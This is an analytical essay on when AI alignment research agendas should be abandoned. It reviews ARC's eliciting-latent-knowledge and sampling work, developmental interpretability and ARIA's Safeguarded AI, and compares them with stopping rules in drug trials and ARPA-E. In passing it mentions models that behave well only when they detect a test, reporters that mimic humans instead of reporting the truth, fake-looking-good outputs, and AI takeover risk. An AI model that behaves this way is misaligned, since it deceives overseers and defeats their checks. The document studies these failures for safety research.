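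In the next round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label what really happened. Suppose the operator could exploit any of 100 software flaws. An observer who thinks of only three will usually miss the one the operator used, so a reporter that imitates the observer will do badly in training. But a reporter could do well by checking all 100, since a person could have thought of any of them. It would still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that nobody knows.

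The builder then gives the operator AI assistants to discover such facts. The breaker answers that teaching people everything the system knows might take far more computing power than training the system did. Finally, the builder searches for the most accurate model of the world that a person could use, and the breaker points out that this model might not include the concept "diamond". Christiano and colleagues assumed throughout that methods such as debate would work as well as anyone could hope, and concluded that they would still not solve this problem.

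Christiano and colleagues argued that a real network would probably do something similar to reasoning with a tidy Bayes net some of the time, in response to the possible objection that no real network reasons that way. They added that it would be strange for a reporter to be honest about a messy system but not about a simple one. This is a fair reason to want a method that handles the simple case, but a weaker reason to discard one that doesn't, because a method that fails only in unlikely cases could still prevent many disasters.

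ARC's rule for judging a single proposal is stricter than anything the other groups wrote down. ARC rejects a proposal if the builder can't answer even one failure story. But the rule sets no condition for ending work on the problem itself, because when every proposal has failed, the builder looks for another. Google DeepMind's two-week rule sets no such condition either.

Christiano and colleagues made one dated forecast about the problem as a whole. They were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard. Early that year the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a competition for new proposals. It received 197 and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. ARC later released a paper on a more mathematical question, how to make good estimates by presuming that things are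 independent until there is a reason to think otherwise, and called this question central to its approach. ARC had learned enough to change the question it was working on, but nobody had defined "significant progress", so whether this met the forecast is a matter of opinion.

### ARC's contest with random testing

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a much more exact target, which was to predict a network's behaviour at least as accurately as random testing does. One of its researchers conceded in *Competing with sampling* that the group had previously had no particular benchmark for deciding whether its methods were good enough.

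Random testing is very slow at finding rare catastrophes. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent things happen at once, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸, and measuring it by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who understood the model well enough to know about the three conditions could measure each one separately, with about three million runs in total.

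ARC believes that this kind of understanding is always possible, and calls the claim the matching sampling principle. In its simplest form, it holds that for every network there is a short explanation of its structure, and that a suitable method can use the explanation to estimate the network's average output with this accuracy:

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

The method may take roughly as long as running the network 1/ε² times, which is what random testing would need for the same accuracy. If ε is 0.01, that means 10,000 runs. For a network that outputs 0 and 1 about equally often, the variance is about 0.25, so the estimate must be within 0.005 of the truth. The full version requires good estimates across many related questions, because otherwise the "explanation" could just contain the answer.

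The method also has to work by deduction, without assuming that inputs it hasn't examined resemble the ones it has. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, a rough analysis suggests that the average output is 0, and the first 100 inputs all produce 1. Random testing would put the average at 1, while ARC's method would put it at 0.0001, counting only the 100 inputs it had checked, until it found a reason for the pattern. This is sensible for a model that may behave well only when it detects a test, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

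This is a good signpost because anyone can run both methods and see which is more accurate. By late 2025, ARC had beaten random testing on several mathematical problems and on simple networks with random weights, though it was still checking its proof for the networks. It had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only one layer was trained.

Trained networks matter most, and they are harder because training builds structure into the weights, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has to find and describe. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's view in 2026, said that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. The researcher wrote that success on simple examples would be a big win and continued failure "a huge red flag", but he didn't say how many failures he meant, or over how long. ARC had also largely set aside its plan for detecting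 outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, like the video of the fake diamond. He could not explain how such a detector would work, and had the impression that none of his colleagues could either.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he described its agenda as a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" that depends on two assumptions. He thinks the first, that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

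That is well below the 25–50% he gave in 2021, but the earlier figure was the chance of finding a method with no known failure story, while the later one is the chance of building working tools in time.

MIRI closed its theory team because it expected the results to come too late. Christiano also expects to have very little time, but he sees ARC as a backup plan. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they do, governments and companies might delay further development by months or years, but people would spend most of that time dealing with emergencies. He therefore wants someone to do the slow thinking beforehand. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

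A commenter asked how existing methods could break down later when, by Christiano's own account, they were failing to align today's models. Christiano replied that by breaking down he meant reaching the point where nobody could get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He also volunteered one of the main arguments against his own project, which is that existing methods may well be good enough in principle and the main danger may be that companies apply them badly. If so, more people should improve those methods and fewer should look for new ones.

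Christiano thinks that if ARC's bet is wrong, there is a significant probability that the group will find out within the next 6 to 12 months. This comes close to setting a date, but it is a forecast, and he did not promise to stop. ARC already has a benchmark, which is to beat random testing. For a full abandonment criterion, it would still have to choose a particular trained network, set a deadline, and decide what its researchers would do if they missed it.

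### Six months to check developmental interpretability

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, July 2023) proposed studying how the parts of a neural network form during training, rather than taking the finished network apart. Its working hypothesis was that many of the important parts form in phase transitions, which are sudden changes like water freezing. Researchers might then be able to understand a network one transition at a time, and could stop training if they saw a dangerous one.

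They took their mathematics from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded. The theory describes an idealised learner that considers every possible setting of a network's weights in the light of the data. The learner prefers groups of settings with low free energy, which, ignoring smaller terms, is:

free energy = n × loss + λ × log n

Here n is the number of training examples, the loss measures the average error, and λ is larger for more complex solutions. For example, a simple solution might have a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 2, and a complex one might have a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 10.

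| Training examples | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the complex solution | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 514 | 559 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 5,018 | 4,992 | Complex |

At about 7,100 examples, the learner begins to favor the complex solution over the simple one, because there is now enough of the same kind of data for a small gain in accuracy to outweigh the extra complexity.

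Real networks do not consider every possible setting. They start from one and adjust it in small steps. Hoogland and colleagues conjectured that most of the sudden changes researchers had seen during training were nevertheless transitions of Watanabe's kind, and reported that the details held up in one very small model. They then listed the simplest ways in which the agenda could fail:

- **Too infrequent:** only a small fraction of the important structures form in phase transitions, and the rest form gradually.
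- **Too frequent:** transitions happen almost constantly, and nobody can tell which ones matter.
- **Too large:** many transitions involve most of the network, so researchers have to interpret the whole thing again each time.
- **Too isolated:** the structures that form in transitions don't add up to an understanding of the finished model.

They already had some evidence against the third. Other researchers had found that networks can perform very well even if training can change them in only a few directions, which suggests that learning is fairly local.

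Hoogland and colleagues set aside the first six months for "sanity checks", in which they would collect examples of phase transitions and compare them with structures that other researchers had already found in trained networks. By the end they expected to know whether the approach "has legs", and they promised to publish an extended update. They had specified which observations would count against the agenda and when they would check for them, which few of the groups in earlier cases had done. But their threshold of "a small fraction" could mean 5% or 30%, and they didn't say what they would do if the approach failed.

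The group published an update, and the research continued. Shortly after the six months were up, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* (Hoogland, 2024) reported that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, emerges in discrete, interpretable stages. This is encouraging because it shows one important ability developing as the group had hoped, but it is only slight evidence about the first way of failing, which concerns the share of all important structures that form this way.

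John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought Hoogland and colleagues had undersold their case for studying phase transitions. He argued that sudden changes are the most important to detect because they come without warning, whereas people can see where a network is heading while it changes slowly. On this view, phase transitions would deserve study even if most structures formed gradually. The agenda could therefore survive the first failure on its list by changing its purpose from understanding networks to warning people about sudden changes.

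In a later review, Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, called the singular learning theory agenda one of the most interesting in the field, but doubted that phase transitions should be at its centre. She thought the theory might explain how networks generalise to new situations whether or not they learn in sudden jumps. She also pointed out that it still needed an account of how its ideal learner relates to the way people train networks in practice.

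The group's own description became broader too. In AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland called developmental interpretability one sub-field of a larger agenda that applies singular learning theory to alignment. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that 10 to 50 people work in the area.

Broadening the agenda is sensible, because the researchers can continue with other parts of the theory if the work on phase transitions fails. It also makes the original list less useful as a test, because a finding that transitions were too rare would have undermined the whole proposal in 2023 but would now undermine only one part of a larger programme.

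A deadline can also be too distant to help. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve the alignment of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within four years, then dissolved it in 2024. A four-year goal doesn't specify what the team should have achieved after one year, so it can't be used to judge whether the research was on course when the team ended. Amodei's target date for interpretability at Anthropic, 2027, has not yet arrived.

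### ARIA's staged funding for Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. As programme director, Dalrymple (2024) set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*. He argued that testing a model can reveal problems but can't rule them out, since testers can only try a finite number of questions. He wanted mathematical guarantees that covered every plausible starting condition.

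The plan relied on a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. For a power grid, experts and AI systems would first build a mathematical model of the grid and agree on what counted as safe. They might require that if demand at noon is within the forecast range, the chance of a blackout in the next hour is at most one in a million. An AI system would then search for a proof that the grid's controller met this requirement. A much simpler program, which people could check by hand, would verify the proof. If the proof failed while the grid was running, a more cautious backup controller would take over.

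Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, and gave each of them a sceptical claim to disprove:

| Technical area | The sceptic's claim | Planned demonstration | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what "safe" means in the real world | A tool that experts without advanced mathematics can use to model their own systems | ARIA expanded it |
| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification would not be economically competitive | A controller with verified safety limits that beats uncertified ones in simulation | ARIA cancelled it |
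| Applications | Nobody would use such systems even if they worked | An organisation that keeps one in real use | ARIA refocused it, starting with cybersecurity |

The programme stated its assumptions clearly. The machine learning demonstration also had a baseline, since its controller had to do better than uncertified ones on both performance and resilience. But Dalrymple described success without saying what would count as failure. He wrote that the programme would be valuable if any one of the three demonstrations succeeded, so a failure in one area would not have been a reason to end it.

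He also put numbers on the programme's larger purpose. He wanted scientists to agree that AI with such guarantees could make superhuman AI safe to use in less than 15 years, and could meanwhile produce more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. That agreement would give rival countries and companies good reason to choose this path together. He estimated that people at the time thought it would take 30 years and produce 3%, and he hoped a successful programme would change those figures to 13 years and 6%.

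ARIA released the money for machine learning in stages. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, up to five teams were paid to spend three and a half months writing full proposals in the first phase, and one non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to do the research in the second. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists the call for the second phase in June 2025.

ARIA never made the award. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalled telling two colleagues shortly before applications closed that they would more likely than not select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said he had not thought of abandoning the process so late, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

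His reason was that AI had improved faster than he expected when he designed the programme. Over the previous year, every new frontier model had been more capable than he had predicted, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, matched his impression. He now expected AI companies to soon develop many of the skills the £18 million was meant to pay for. ARIA moved the money to the first technical area, to build open tools that those companies' models could use.

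None of the three sceptical claims had come true. Instead, the plan's implicit assumption that general-purpose AI would not acquire these skills soon enough on its own had failed. Dewar and colleagues found something similar in the US Army's plans, where only the implicit assumptions seemed to matter. ARIA could have set a signpost for this assumption in 2024, for example by choosing a set of modelling and proof tasks and agreeing to reconsider the award if an ordinary commercial model could do most of them.

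The decision looks sound on the evidence Dalrymple gave. Better general models may make it unnecessary to train special ones to write proofs, but they aren't evidence that a controller with verified safety limits can compete with one that has none. The machine learning work was supposed to test that claim, and the test now depends on the applications work.

Because ARIA paid in stages, it could still move the £18 million when Dalrymple changed his mind. But the stages did not prompt anyone to ask whether to go on. The selection process covered only which team should win. Whether to fund any team at all came up only because of a chance remark in conversation. A scheduled review could have raised this question before the teams spent more than three months on their proposals.

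The programme's purpose changed as well. In the 2025 announcement, ARIA said its conviction in the original vision was unchanged. In *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, gave an additional reason for the change. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. In explaining the change, she did not say what had made agreement less likely or revisit Dalrymple's figures, which had been about persuading rival powers to choose the same path.

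ARIA's programme is due to end in late 2027. Its current call is for teams that will use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break what they build. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and has told applicants that it may fund nobody in a given round, pause the call or close it early.

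## What other fields have learned about stopping rules

ARIA nearly awarded £18 million because nobody had scheduled a decision about whether to award it. We can't tell from one programme whether a rule set in advance would have helped. Psychologists, drug companies, statisticians and research funders have faced the same problem many more times, and some have measured the results.

### Putting more money into one's own mistakes

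In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw published an experiment with 240 business students, who each played an executive at an imaginary company. Half of them chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development. The other half were told that someone else had chosen. Everyone then read how the divisions had done over the next five years. For some students the chosen division had improved, and for others it had declined. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

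Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it go badly gave that division about $13 million on average, compared with about $9 million from the other three groups. The division's need for money can't explain the difference, because students who had inherited the bad choice saw the same figures and gave less. Giving more to a struggling division isn't necessarily a mistake, since it may need the money most, but Staw concluded that these students were trying to justify their earlier decision. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more into a failing choice because one made it.

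FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two later attempts to reproduce the result. Białek and colleagues failed in 2021, and Schultze and Schulz-Hardt got mixed results in 2022. People may well escalate their commitment in some situations, but it would be rash to assume that anyone who starts a project will be unable to judge it.

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to make people respond to bad news. Three worked best: making a bad outcome less threatening to the person who had to decide, judging people on how they reached a decision instead of how it turned out, and setting a minimum target with the understanding that missing it would lead to a change of policy. The third is very close to an abandonment criterion, so this study is the most direct experimental support for setting one in advance.

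FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed replication of this study too. In 2021 Schulz-Hardt and colleagues followed the original materials as closely as they could but did not find the same effects, so they ran a second experiment with a stronger manipulation. They tested whether it matters what people are accountable for, not whether minimum targets work, so the failed replication is a reason to trust the 1992 study less in general but does not directly test the result about targets.

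Most of this research used students in controlled settings. *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) tested two pieces of advice in a working organisation. It found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone who did not make the first one, but no support for trying to prevent escalation by lowering the risk that a project will fail.

Alignment researchers differ from Staw's students in ways that could strengthen or weaken the bias. They have spent years on an agenda and their reputations may depend on it, but they also know far more about it than a student knows about an imaginary company. Google DeepMind's team cut back its work on SAEs after investing heavily in them, and Soares and Yudkowsky closed a team they had set up themselves. Neither case looks like escalation, but both are in the record because the groups stopped. A group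 that should have stopped and didn't would have published no announcement, so nobody can tell from such cases how common escalation is in the field.

### Why drug companies keep failing projects alive

Drug companies have a lot of experience with failure. A drug that looks promising in the laboratory and in animals has to pass three phases of trials in people. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it on many more patients. A company can save a great deal through what people in the industry call a quick kill, which means ending a bad project before the later trials.

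In *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (2015), Peck, Lendrem and colleagues thought better tests would help, but that the real obstacles were behavioural, cultural and organisational. Scientists are too optimistic and don't like to give up projects they have put a lot into. Companies reward people more for advancing a drug than for ending a failing one. Sometimes there is also no better project to move to.

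A Chinese forum post, *终止新药研发项目为何如此困难?* by ipsvirus (2015), reproduces their seven-step plan. They wanted companies to reward good decisions rather than good outcomes, count ending work on an unmarketable drug as a success, and point out what else the money could fund. They also wanted companies to drop targets for how many projects advance, or at least tie them to quality, because people game such targets. This is consistent with the 1992 result about minimum targets, because those give people a reason to end a bad project, while targets for how many projects advance give them a reason to continue it.

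*Schrödinger's Pipeline and the Outsourcing of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues, 2020) calls the reluctance to end failing projects "progression bias". It compares a project to a sealed box that may or may not contain a marketable drug. A company can run only so many projects at once, so one that will fail takes the place of one that might have worked. Large companies had begun to leave more research to small ones, partly because they believed small firms would be better at ending failing projects. McMeekin and colleagues expect the opposite, because a firm with only one drug has the most to lose by ending it.

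Many alignment organisations resemble the small firm because they exist to pursue one theory. If McMeekin and colleagues are right, these organisations are the least likely to want to set a stopping criterion in advance, even though they most need one.

A commentator in the forum post thinks the seven steps would have been disastrous for some of the most successful drugs in history. The first animal model for statins showed no effect, Prozac failed its first Phase II trial, and the first proton pump inhibitor to reach human trials was too toxic. The commentator argues that bad projects aren't obviously bad. In their rough estimate, a company that picks winners 5% of the time will go under and one that picks them 10% of the time will become a giant, so the differences are very hard to see in advance.

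Both sides can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company has 1,000 projects, of which 50 would become good drugs. It uses an early test that ends 80% of the bad projects but also, by mistake, 20% of the good ones. That leaves 40 good projects and 190 bad ones, so the success rate rises from 5% to 17%, even though the company has lost ten good drugs. The test also frees 770 places, and if new projects are as good as the old ones, about 38 of those places will go to good drugs. The test is well worth using, but only because the company has hundreds of new projects to try.

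### AstraZeneca before and after the 5R framework

AstraZeneca made a change of this kind in 2011, after reviewing its projects from 2005 to 2010. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) reports that the company had let an unusually large number of drugs through Phase I that then failed in Phase II. It had judged teams by how many compounds they had in active testing, which gave them a reason to advance anything that met minimal standards. In 40% of the projects that ended because the drug didn't work, the team had lacked either clear data linking the drug's target to the disease or access to a well-validated animal model.

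The company also developed back-up molecules in case a main drug failed, but many were only slight variations on the original. One project had seven, and all seven failed because of the same toxicology finding. The number of back-ups made the project look much safer than it was.

AstraZeneca (2021) describes the new approach, the 5R framework, as a focus on quality over quantity. Each project needs:

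- the right target, with a strong link to the disease;
- the right tissue, meaning that the drug reaches the intended part of the body and has the right effect there;
- the right safety, which the company tries to establish as far as possible before testing the drug on people;
- the right patients, those likely to benefit most;
- the right commercial potential.

These criteria for judging a project are not, by themselves, a stopping rule. But the company also began to rely on explicit "go" and "no-go" rules, according to Senchaudhuri's *Maximizing Preclinical Knowledge for Optimal R&D*, a post for a company that sells software for such decisions. The post also gives most of the figures below. The success rates are AstraZeneca's own.

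| | 2005–2010 | 2012–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug candidates that made it through Phase III | 4% | 19% |
| New discovery programmes | 287 | 76 |
| Share of back-up programmes | 28% | Under 7% |
| Large-scale compound screens per year | 45 | 20 |

The success rate rose nearly fivefold, but PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* (2018) points out that the company was studying far fewer molecules and that the number entering Phase III had not changed since 2010. This was still an improvement, because the company got as many drugs to the last stage with much less work. The article also raises a version of the commentator's worry, that companies which choose their targets so strictly leave less room for lucky discoveries such as Viagra.

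A lot else changed at AstraZeneca in those years. Chemistry World's *The cost cutting trend is set to continue as big pharma reels* reports plans to cut 7,300 jobs and replace in-house neuroscience with a "virtual" unit of 40 to 50 scientists, who would coordinate research done elsewhere. If neuroscience projects failed more often than others, dropping them would by itself have raised the average success rate. After becoming chief executive in October 2012, Pascal Soriot narrowed the company to three core therapeutic areas, according to Pink Sheet's *Revamping AstraZeneca, Soriot Calls For Focus And Speedier Innovation*. BioCentury's *AstraZeneca restructuring* (2013) describes his plan to move research and development to three sites and cut another 1,600 jobs.

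The science improved too. *Six decades of evidence* lists better target validation, modelling of how drugs behave in the body, biomarkers, patient selection and safety testing among the changes behind the rise from 4% to 19%. AstraZeneca says 90% of its pipeline now matches drugs to particular groups of patients, up from 10% in 2009.

An industry-wide recovery probably doesn't explain AstraZeneca's improvement. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* found that the overall success rate for drug development fell from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013 before it began to rise, so AstraZeneca was improving while many others were doing badly. In an outside comparison, however, AstraZeneca was about average for 2006 to 2022 as a whole. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, counted 129 AstraZeneca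 drugs in clinical trials and 17 first approvals in those years, a rate of 13.2%, compared with an average of 14.3% for 18 large companies. This doesn't contradict the company's figures, because it starts the count at a later stage and combines the years before and after the change.

The figures are good evidence that AstraZeneca's decisions improved overall, but weak evidence that stopping rules were the reason. AstraZeneca cut its new discovery programmes by almost three-quarters, so its success rate could have risen because it started fewer bad projects rather than because it ended them sooner. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) added that the data covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that testing the framework on novel biology would be more informative. That untested case is the relevant one for alignment research, which has hardly any well-established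 targets.

### How a futility rule works

In clinical trials, researchers can calculate the effects of a stopping rule before they use it. A futility rule ends a trial early if the results so far make success unlikely. Suppose the existing treatment helps 20% of patients, and a company wants to develop a new drug only if it helps about 40%. The company plans to give the drug to 43 patients and to continue to a larger trial if it helps at least 13 of them. The company also adds a futility rule that ends the trial if the drug has helped 3 or fewer of the first 13 patients.

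| | Drug that helps 20% of patients | Drug that helps 40% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the trial ends after 13 patients | 75% | 17% |
| Chance that the drug goes on to a larger trial | 5% | 80% |

If the drug is no better than the existing treatment, the company will test it on about 21 patients on average instead of 43. However, it will abandon about one good drug in six after 13 patients. Nobody can avoid such errors entirely, but the company knows how often to expect them and can choose a more lenient rule if one in six seems too many.

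These percentages are correct only if the company checks the results at the times it set in advance and at no others. Suppose a manager also checks after five patients and ends the trial if the drug has helped none of them. A good drug will fail to help any of the first five patients about 8% of the time, and some of those trials would have shown enough benefit by the 13th patient to continue. The extra check raises the chance of abandoning a good drug early from 17% to 20%.

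Testing the data repeatedly causes a bigger problem when people are hoping for good news. By the usual standard, a trial of a worthless drug has a 5% chance of a positive result if researchers test the data once, at the end. If they test at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as a result is positive, the chance rises to about 14%, and with ten tests it is about 19%. Statisticians deal with this by fixing the number of tests beforehand and requiring stronger evidence at each one. With five tests, a threshold of about 1.6% for each brings the overall chance back to 5%.

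Under Bayes's theorem, the data mean the same thing however often anybody has looked at them, provided the calculation includes all the data and the inputs were on record. But a regulator also wants to know how often companies will get worthless drugs through, and that depends heavily on the number of looks.

Alignment researchers routinely make repeated attempts at the same problem. Under Google DeepMind's two-week limit, a team could make 26 attempts in a year. If each had an independent 5% chance of looking successful by luck, the chance of at least one false success would be 74%. Retraining an SAE or trying a new version of debate also counts as another attempt. Researchers who are exploring can't always say in advance how many attempts they will make, but they can report how many they made. Readers need that number to judge the attempt that worked.

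As another safeguard, large trials usually have an independent committee examine the interim results, which the people running the trial don't see. The committee can recommend continuing even after a drug has met the futility rule, for instance because of new evidence from another trial. Statisticians often allow for this by calculating the risk of a false positive as if everyone would ignore the futility rule. An alignment group could treat its own criterion the same way.

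### ARPA-E and the power to end projects

ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, is a closer comparison because it funds research whose results nobody can specify precisely. Congress told it to set milestones and "just as quickly terminate or restructure projects if such milestones are not achieved", as quoted in *INSIGHT ISSUE 2* (2022), a magazine from the cable maker Prysmian. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency reviews milestones every quarter and has funded more than 1,000 projects since 2009.

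Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* describes termination as the manager's decision, so a missed milestone doesn't end a project automatically. The milestone sets what the researchers should have achieved by a certain date, and at the quarterly review someone has to consider what to do if they haven't.

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses the agency's internal data to study how its staff used this power. Staff could abandon a project, or shrink or extend its budget or timeline. They made changes frequently, most often to timelines. Poor performance predicted changes better than strong performance did, so staff used their power more to deal with trouble than to expand what was going well.

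Managers can change projects often without ending many of them. A manager may respond to a missed milestone by allowing six more months, which might be a sensible repair or an escalation of commitment to a failing project. Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects with a reduced budget or shortened timeline produced fewer short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. This suggests that managers were cutting weaker projects. But losing money halfway through may also cause a team to publish less, so the comparison can't fully show that the managers chose well.

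Goldstein and Kearney concluded that active management can make this kind of research funding more productive if the agency is also willing to take large risks at the start. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) lists active project management among the features that help the agency, but notes that such features don't ensure success and that an agency without them could still succeed. Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks* reports that other Energy Department programmes have also begun to end weak projects early.

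ARPA-E has two advantages over an alignment group that judges its own work. Its managers don't do the research, so they don't lose their own work when a project ends. They also leave after a few years, so a project that outlasts the manager who chose it will be reviewed by someone who didn't choose it. Dunegan and colleagues would predict that this helps. Alignment groups rarely have either advantage, but their funders don't do the research either and could attach milestones to grants.

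Stricter stopping rules may also change what people attempt. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes how DARPA, the defence agency on which ARPA-E is modelled, made more use of go/no-go milestones after 2001 and ended projects that missed them. Over the same period, the share of its funding going to university researchers halved. The agency was moving towards applied work anyway, so the milestones may not have caused this. But milestones are easier to write for a prototype than for a theory, so an alignment funder who insisted on them could unintentionally end up with fewer theorists.

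### How far the lessons apply to alignment

Drug companies and ARPA-E can tolerate losing good projects because they have so many. The invented drug company's early test wrongly ended 20% of its good projects, but the company could replace them from the next few hundred. Suppose alignment has six serious agendas, only one of which would work, and each faces a test with the same error rates. The field would have a 20% chance of dropping the only agenda that would have worked, and might have nothing to replace it. A criterion for dropping a whole agenda should therefore be more lenient than one for a drug, unless other groups are pursuing the same idea. It should also more often lead to shrinking the agenda than to stopping it, because a few people who continue the work can revive it later.

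A more serious difference is that alignment researchers cannot yet check early signs of success against eventual outcomes. AstraZeneca knew how its earlier projects had turned out, so it could find that only 27% of Phase II projects had failed among those where teams reported a known genetic link between the target and the disease. One early sign in alignment is whether a tool can find a goal that colleagues have planted in a model. Nobody has yet seen whether tools that pass this test also find the unplanned goals of a system more capable than people.

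Azoulay and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem at DARPA and ARPA-E. One success can justify many failures, but when only one idea in a thousand works, successes are too rare to measure before politicians have to decide whether to renew a programme. The National Academies give the example of gallium nitride. Researchers looking for an efficient blue light source used it to transform lighting, but the full effect took decades to appear. An energy agency can eventually find out whether it backed the right projects, whereas alignment researchers may have only a few years, and if they are badly wrong they may have no chance to use what they learned.

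Alignment groups therefore can't borrow a threshold from these fields. They have no way to calculate how often their rule will reject a sound idea, as the drug company did when it arrived at 17%. The arithmetic of repeated looks still applies in full, because it depends on chance and not on the subject. The advice to let someone else judge is more tentative, since it rests on psychological experiments with a poor record of replication and one conditional result from a working organisation. But following it, even unnecessarily, takes only an afternoon of an outsider's time.

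The evidence applies better to smaller projects within an agenda, because there are many of them and many finish within weeks. A team could record what it expected from each project, when it planned to stop, whether it granted an extension, and whether anyone was still using the result a year later. If only two of 40 extended projects had produced anything useful, the team would have good reason to grant fewer extensions. But it would have learned nothing about whether the tools will work on much more capable systems, which the whole agenda assumes.
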